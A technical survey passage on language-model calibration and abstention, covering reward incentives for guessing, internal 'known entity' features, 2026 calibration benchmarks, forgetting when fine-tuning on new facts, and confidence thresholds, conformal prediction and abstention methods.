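The control model, in the last row, was trained on "I don't know" as often as the model above it, but it didn't learn to use the phrase selectively. Learning to do so therefore depends on which training examples contain the phrase, not just on how many do.

The MMLU results show how fine-tuning can directly create overconfidence. If the right answer to an unfamiliar question is equally likely to be any of the four letters, the first model is calibrated because it gives its choice a probability of 25%. The second model gives its choice about 50% but is still right only a quarter of the time.

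Rewards have a similar effect. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. One version also charged 3 points for declining to answer, and the other charged nothing. A random guess among four options earns, on average,

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

Random guessing scores better than −3 on average but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the version that scored −3 for declining increasingly guessed at random, while the version that scored 0 for declining increasingly declined. The same happened on TriviaQA. When declining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

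Reward models also have a default for unfamiliar answers. They gave high rewards to unfamiliar answers of any kind when all the unfamiliar examples in their training were correct, and low rewards when all were wrong. Kang and colleagues found that overly high rewards do more harm than overly low ones, because they can teach a language model to invent facts. Reward models trained to avoid overestimates made long answers, such as biographies, more accurate.

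### Features that respond to known names

To decline unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones, a model needs some internal signal that distinguishes the two. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, using names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

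In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that separated the two most clearly were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of a famous player's name, and on the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

The features also affected the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the feature for unknown names, and much less often when they removed it. Strengthening the feature for known names made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

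The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to decline questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. The feature for unknown names also weakens the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude in 2025. A circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and features for known names switch it off. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when the circuit is switched off by mistake. This could happen when a name is familiar but the fact is not, for example when someone asks for the birthday of a scientist whose work appears often in the training data.

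### A signal to abstain that comes too late

If models contain such signals, we need to explain why they still answer so often. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before the model produces its first token, they compare two logits:

margin = (highest logit of any token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of any token that starts an abstention)

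A positive margin means that the most likely start of an answer is more probable than the most likely start of an abstention. In one example, Qwen 3.5 had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the start of an answer about 26 times as probable. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

The margin helped predict whether a question had an answer. On average, an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one 81% of the time. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

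To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and feed-forward layer an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the rest, while also pushing all gates open in one run and closed in another. The circuit consists of the components whose gates resisted this push, typically about 5% of the total. Components that push the model toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push it toward abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lead answering has already gained.

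Multiplying the later parts' output by as much as 1,000 left most unsupported answers in place. A small classifier that reads the whole circuit's activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone did. The separate components therefore contained the information, but some of it was lost when the model added them together.

No one could have answered most of these questions, because either they had no definite answer or the researchers had removed the passage containing the answer. A question about the mayor's birth year does have an answer, but the model hasn't learned it, so the same circuit may respond less strongly to that question.

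### Measurements from 2026

Questions about local knowledge are a demanding test of how models handle unfamiliar material. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) collects 1,064 questions in 11 languages on topics such as customs, history and idioms. Each question came from local sources and had one short, checkable answer. The researchers found direct evidence in English for fewer than 5% of the non-English questions.

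Chen and colleagues tested 21 models. Most were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.1%, for GPT-5.2. The researchers call this reasonable calibration, but the error is still very large. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ECE of 58.9% and Qwen3-Next 68.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE of 39.1% is hard to reconcile with its overall accuracy of 67.9%, because overconfidence alone could then produce an ECE of at most 32.1%. The calibration test may have used different answers from those used to measure accuracy, or the model may have been underconfident on some of them.

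The models' answers to the same question were often inconsistent, even though their stated confidence was high. When a question was sampled several times, choosing the best answer gave a far higher score than choosing the worst.

Models also differed in how often they gave no definite answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
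| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5, but a test that counts only right answers would rank it far lower. Kalai and colleagues describe how this kind of scoring encourages models to guess when they are unsure.

A second benchmark from July, *Confidence Bench*, found much better calibration. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote its 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, specific words in well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. The benchmark uses a Brier score based on that one probability,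 and lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence but only 0.06 at 25%. Random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. It would have scored 0.143 if it had stated that figure as its confidence on every question, so its varying confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367.

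The best models were underconfident about the facts they couldn't know. They typically stated 25% confidence but chose the right option more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were less plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

The format probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. ConfidenceBench gives the model four options and a scale that marks 25% as a random guess, so the model has an obvious figure to use when it is unsure. The questions about the kiosk and similar details are also plainly unanswerable. MSQA questions have no options, and their wording gives little sign that the model lacks the answer.

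Chen and colleagues tested their questions on three models and flagged those the models usually answered correctly, so that reviewers could revise or replace them. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy more than confidence, so models look more overconfident than they would on a random selection of questions.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that overconfidence depended on question difficulty in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across all tests, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, where accuracy was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well. People show the same pattern. A likely reason is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too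 little on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues varied only the difficulty of a question by asking models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Models trained to reason before answering had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7% over all ranges, compared with 15.0% for the others. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident, stating 49.8% when its guesses had a 54.0% chance of being right. However, the range and the person's age show how hard each of these questions is. The question about the mayor's birth year contains no such clue, so a model that is well calibrated on life expectancy may still be overconfident about the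 mayor.

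## What happens to confidence when a model is taught new facts?

Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can make it forget facts it already knew. The effect on its confidence is less clear, because most researchers have counted wrong answers without recording probabilities. The few studies that measure confidence give mixed results. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of new facts in contexts where they are wrong, but training on material the model doesn't know can also improve its calibration.

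### How new facts displace old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what PaLM 2, an older Google model, already knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the facts into four groups and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each group. The table shows accuracy on test questions that were not in the training data, at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through it. "Well-known" facts are those in the first group.

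| Original model's answers to the training questions | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
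| Never right (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues also mixed known and unknown facts in varying shares. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference at that point. The harm came later, as the model learned them. A simple formula fits the results well:

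accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, and accuracy is in percent. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

### Habit, capacity or interference?

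Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, including unknown facts lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points.

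They compare three explanations. The model may learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer. It may have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. Or learning a fact about one name may also change the answers for similar names, which is called interference.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points after the model learned a million facts about places with city-like names. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale tested.

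Of these explanations, interference is the only one under which the names themselves should matter. Limited capacity should have caused heavy losses with the identifiers too, since the model had just as many facts to store. A general habit of answering should also have developed in both cases, because the model practised answering unknown questions equally often.

Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting increased with similarity:

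| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each name has a key k, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each possible answer y has a list u_y. A single matrix W stores all the facts, and the logit of answer y for name x is

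s_y(x) = u_y · W kₓ

Fine-tuning on a new fact changes W. To a first approximation, this changes the logit of answer y for an old name by

η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

where η is the size of the training step, u_new belongs to the new answer, and ū is the average over all answers, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor is the overlap between the two names' keys. If it is zero, learning the new fact leaves the old one alone.

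Suppose that when the model is asked about Milan, its logit for Italy is 2 higher than its logit for Greece, so Italy has 88% of the probability that the two share. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which raises Greece's logit relative to Italy's by 4 for questions about Bergadena. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the shift for Milan is 2.8, so Greece leads by 0.8 and has 69% of the shared probability. If the overlap is only 0.1, Italy still leads by 1.6.

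After M new facts, the risk of forgetting an old one depends on the ratio

m / (η √(S/d)), where S = M × average squared overlap

Here m is the old answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, and d is the length of each key. A smaller ratio means a higher risk, so the model should be more likely to forget answers it was less confident in. The results fit this prediction. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the original model knew only under some prompts, compared with 13 points from the starting level on well-known facts.

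The formula doesn't fit every comparison. With the similarities in the table, S would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers but at most 10,000 for 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. One possible reason is that much of the measured similarity is common to all names and causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative and say it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much.

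### A habit of answering is still possible

The evidence for interference counts against the idea that the model learned a habit of answering instead of declining, but doesn't rule it out. Such a habit would mostly affect questions that the original model couldn't answer, but Kaplan and colleagues tested questions it could answer, so their test would miss much of the effect. The model could also have learned to guess only when a question contains a random identifier, which would leave its answers about real cities unchanged.

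Gekhman and colleagues favored the habit explanation because errors also increased on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. For example, a model that learned answers it hadn't known about where places are located also made more errors about who founded companies. This effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 in the formula instead of −8.3.

They also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results for a training set that was half unknown, at the best stopping point:

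| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model trained to say "I don't know" gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% with longer training. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model answers unfamiliar questions the way its unfamiliar training examples were answered.

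### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting with self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then continued training on known and unknown facts, adding a penalty when the model's token probabilities moved away from the saved copy's:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × divergence from the saved copy

They also tried training only some of the model's layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and appear to store many facts.

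| Training method | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak. Training only the attention layers taught it the question format but almost none of the new facts, so this method is useful only when the new facts are unwanted. In the larger models, this restriction was too weak, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only a single weight matrix in each attention layer. Methods that directly limited changes to the weights, such as weight decay, left accuracy on known facts no higher than 83.4%.

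The loss formula implies that self-distillation, like label smoothing, limits confidence in the new facts. If the answer is a single token to which the saved copy gives almost no probability, the combined loss under Kaplan and colleagues' settings is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of between about 50% and 63%. A model that has learned over 90% of the new facts could therefore be underconfident about them, but Kaplan and colleagues tested its accuracy, not its calibration.

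Another remedy is to finish training with known facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used biographies of invented people so they could control exactly which facts a model had seen. When they replaced every training fact of one type, such as people's universities, with unknown ones, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

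Dang and colleagues then trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. The late training also helped with types of fact that it did not include, so its benefit did not come only from repeating known answers.

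They attribute the errors to reduced attention to the person's name in the question. Attention to names fell along with accuracy, and penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the errors. In *How do language models learn facts?*, however, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) taught a small transformer about new people and found that it quickly forgot many facts about the old ones, while its attention patterns barely changed. They also reproduced the forgetting in a simple network with no attention layers. Changes in attention may therefore make forgetting worse, but they aren't necessary for it.

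### New facts in unrelated contexts

A new fact can also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models short texts from a collection of 1,320, one at a time. After learning a text that connects joy with the color vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin.

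Sun and colleagues measured this through token probabilities:

spread = average of (probability of the word after learning / probability before)

The average is over other contexts on the same theme, such as other sentences about colors. A large ratio doesn't always mean high confidence. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, but the model will still rarely output the word.

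Spreading was common when the model had originally given the word a probability below about 0.1% in the new text, and rare above that level. Showing the model a text three times was enough to produce this pattern. Sun and colleagues reduced the spread by rewriting texts to introduce the surprising word gradually, which lowered the ratio by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models. They also tried discarding the largest 8% of weight changes, which lowered the ratio by 96% in PaLM 2 while still letting the model learn the text, but they don't know why this works.

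The increase in probability can be much larger with knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to insert a single fact. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) tested GPT-J, an older open model, on questions related to an inserted fact but with a different answer. One editing method raised the average probability of the inserted answer from 0.27% to 41.03%, even though it was wrong for these questions. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that edited models gave inserted facts an average probability of 98% to 99%, higher than unedited models give the facts they recall. Such confidence may be justified when the question is about the inserted fact itself, but not when the inserted answer is wrong.

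### Is the model still calibrated?

Few studies measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy as it learns new facts. Zucchet and colleagues did so indirectly while training their small transformer from scratch. They compared its loss on people who weren't in its training data with the loss of an ideal model that gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. If there are 50 equally common universities, the ideal model gives each one 2%, for a loss of 3.9. A model that gives 90% to a randomly chosen university has an average loss of about 6.1.

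The transformer became overconfident about people outside its training data as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, and its loss on them rose above the ideal level. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its confidence partly distinguished the two groups.

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that training on unknown material can improve calibration. They fine-tuned the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on six mixtures of known and unknown multiple-choice science questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest when all the training questions were unknown and tended to rise with the share of known ones. The same trend appeared with medical questions that had no answer options.

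When the training questions were known, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. The cause is probably the same pressure from cross-entropy that inflates confidence in image classifiers. When the questions were unknown, accuracy and confidence rose together.

Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, because a model can become less accurate and better calibrated at the same time. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while average confidence falls from 95% to 65%, the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 5. Learning to answer an unknown multiple-choice question can also differ from memorizing an isolated fact, because the question may require reasoning the model has not mastered.

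Removing a quarter of the known questions from the training data improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead used label smoothing or similar methods to limit the model's confidence only on questions it already knew. This lowered Llama 3's expected calibration error by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this in 216 combinations of models, tasks and confidence scores. Fine-tuning made the scores worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 cases and better in 104. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement between samples tended to become underconfident. The tasks included translation and mathematics, so the changes can't be attributed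 to new facts alone.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence by testing whether models can judge which questions they are able to answer. Teaching new facts made all seven models tested more accurate, but made six of them worse at this judgement. Retraining the judgement afterwards corrected much of the problem and preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

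## When can low confidence be trusted as a reason to abstain?

Low confidence is a good reason to abstain if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and if engineers set the confidence threshold for abstaining on data similar to what the model will receive in use. Dataset shift can undermine both conditions. When it does, confident errors pass the threshold, and the model may also withhold many correct answers.

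### How costs set the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns R points, a wrong one costs W and abstaining costs A. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns pR − (1 − p)W on average, while abstaining earns −A. Answering is therefore better when

p > (W − A) / (R + W)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The same calculation gives the 80% threshold in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, where a wrong answer lost 4 points. If abstaining loses half a point because a person then has to handle the case, the 75% threshold falls to 62.5%.

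Under Chow's rule, a classifier should abstain when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining and an error has a loss of 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form for any number of classes. It is named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The exact probability matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

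Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and abstentions when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help a network that is overconfident about one class but not the others.

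A system that answers only above a confidence threshold can be judged by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose 95% of its answers are right. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, the average score per answer is 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8. If the data then shift and accuracy falls to 60% while confidence stays the same, the average becomes 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, which is worse than always abstaining. But coverage hasn't changed, so there is no warning until somebody labels some of the new data.

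### Ranking and calibration

How well a confidence threshold can work depends on ranking, which is whether the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration helps an engineer decide where to set the threshold. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, with 70% confidence in every right answer and 60% in every wrong one. A threshold of 75% would reject everything, but a threshold of 65% would accept exactly the right answers. If the model instead had 80% confidence in all 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate right from wrong.

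Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with a perfect ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one. If a model's overall accuracy is a, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. A model that gets 80 of 100 inputs right could therefore reach 88.9% accuracy at 90% coverage. With a random ranking, its accuracy would stay at 80% at any coverage. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between real models and a perfect ranking to ambiguous inputs, limits of the model, ranking errors and chance variation in small samples, as well as imperfect training and dataset shift.

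Temperature scaling does little for ranking. With two classes, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the chosen class's lead. A larger lead gives higher confidence at every temperature, so the order never changes. With more classes, confidence depends on the lead over each rival, and the order can change. Here are two inputs to a four-class network:

| Input | Leads over the three rivals | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
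|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 10 and 10 | 88.1% | 72.4% |
| B | 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2 | 89.1% | 62.3% |

Raising the temperature shifts substantial probability to all three of B's competing classes but to only one of A's, so B's confidence falls below A's. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), such reversals are rare in practice and have a negligible effect on accuracy at a given coverage. To improve the ranking, engineers need a score that uses more information, for example from the network's features or from several models.

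### Questions from unfamiliar sources

Distribution shift can make confidence a poor way to rank answers overall, even when it separates right from wrong answers within each data source. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. They tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one built from news articles or trivia.

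The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of questions from the five other datasets. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to match its accuracy. At 60% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A confidence threshold therefore accepted many unfamiliar questions while rejecting familiar ones that the model was more likely to get right. A single temperature can't correct this, because it would have to raise confidence on SQuAD and lower it on the other questions.

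Kamath and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether each answer was right. It used only seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Its training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, always a different one from the dataset in the test. The table averages all 20 such pairings:

| Score used for the threshold | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
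|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Own confidence, after also training the model on the extra dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Same error predictor, with added dropout features | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training an error predictor only on SQuAD raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 5.5 points, so most of the gain came from having a predictor at all. Removing passage length from the predictor's features lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, probably because length differs between sources and helps the predictor tell them apart. Averaging 30 dropout passes, with no error predictor, gave 57.5% coverage but took 30 times as much computation.

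The error predictor hardly helped when all the test questions came from SQuAD or all came from elsewhere. The extra dataset was more useful when it resembled the test data. Two trivia datasets that both used web snippets were each useful when the test questions came from the other, but none of the datasets helped much with questions that require combining several facts. Refusing every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because the model answered many of them correctly.

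### When confident errors multiply

A stronger shift can make the confidence ranking almost useless. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated clouds, blur and sensor noise. On clean pictures, abstaining on the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption worsened, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident networks it became negative, meaning that the discarded answers were more accurate than the ones kept.

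For about 10% of the test pictures, the network was confident and wrong even though the corruption had changed their features considerably. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved this problem. Lehmann and colleagues suggest abstaining based on the change in features, though they did not test whether this would work better.

Confidence can also stay high when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames from each video. At each number of frames, answers with higher confidence still tended to be more accurate. However, a confidence threshold for answering that was chosen using all the frames may be too low when there are fewer, because confidence doesn't fall to reflect the missing evidence.

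### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It measures a model's performance on labelled examples and uses the results to set a cutoff with a proven error limit. An engineer takes n examples that the network did not train on and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct class. If α is the acceptable miss rate, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, where

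k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new input, the method returns every class with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds q at most 10% of the time. The returned classes therefore include the correct one at least 90% of the time, however poorly calibrated the network is.

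If a system answers only when the set contains one class, more than 10% of its answers can be wrong, because the 90% is an average over all inputs, including those on which it abstains. For example, if it answers 500 of 1,000 inputs and all 100 misses are among them, 20% of its answers are wrong.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that it keeps the expected loss below a chosen limit if the loss is bounded and changes in only one direction as the cutoff rises. For abstention, this can limit the share of all the questions a system receives that it answers wrongly. If the limit is 5% and the system answers only 10% of questions, up to half of its answers could still be wrong.

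All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose q is 0.7, so the method returns every class that the network gives a probability of at least 30%. If a hospital's new scanner causes the network to give the correct class a probability below 30% on 35% of scans, the returned sets will miss the correct class on those scans, although the engineer set the method up for a 10% miss rate.

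Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use the same reasoning to certify that mild changes, such as a slight rotation, won't change a network's answer. The certificate needs no labels, and its limit on failures held in all 84 test runs. But a stable answer isn't necessarily right, and networks trained on retinal scans gave many wrong answers that mild changes didn't alter.

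### Learning to abstain or filtering the answers

Engineers can either train a language model to say "I don't know" or use a separate threshold to decide when it abstains. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at equal coverage on three open models and three sets of factual questions. One of the training methods, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

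The models trained with TruthRL made fewer errors than the original models did when those abstained if their sampled answers fell below a threshold of agreement. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, as its models weren't better at choosing when to abstain. The original models would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions the TruthRL models declined, and on 84.6% of those declined using the threshold.

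A model's error rate on the questions it answers depends on both how often it can answer correctly and how well it chooses which questions to decline. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it declines 30, including 25 it would have got wrong. It then makes 15 errors in 70 answers, or 21%. If training also corrects three of those errors, the error rate falls to 17%, even though the model is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

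Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, then decided when to abstain by setting a threshold on the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the probe's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than that of TruthRL, which trains models to abstain, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other such methods. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, as the probe did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But a threshold is much easier to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed the share of questions it answered by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

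Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran a similar comparison with a version of Qwen3 that has 14 billion weights. For a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and abstaining scores 0. At τ = 0.75, these are the scores from the 1, −3 and 0 rule divided by four. They tested four versions of reinforcement learning and three filters for deciding whether to release the original model's answer. Two filters used P(True), the model's probability that its proposed answer is correct, one with calibration and one without. The third was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of its own answers to recognize which were right.

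The table shows scores and coverage averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. All training and calibration used TriviaQA, so NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, tests how well the methods transfer.

| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | NQ-Open score | NQ-Open error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 74.1% |
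| Best reinforcement learning version | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 48.5% |
| P(True), uncalibrated | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 70.4% |
| P(True), calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 63.6% |
| Trained filter | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | – |

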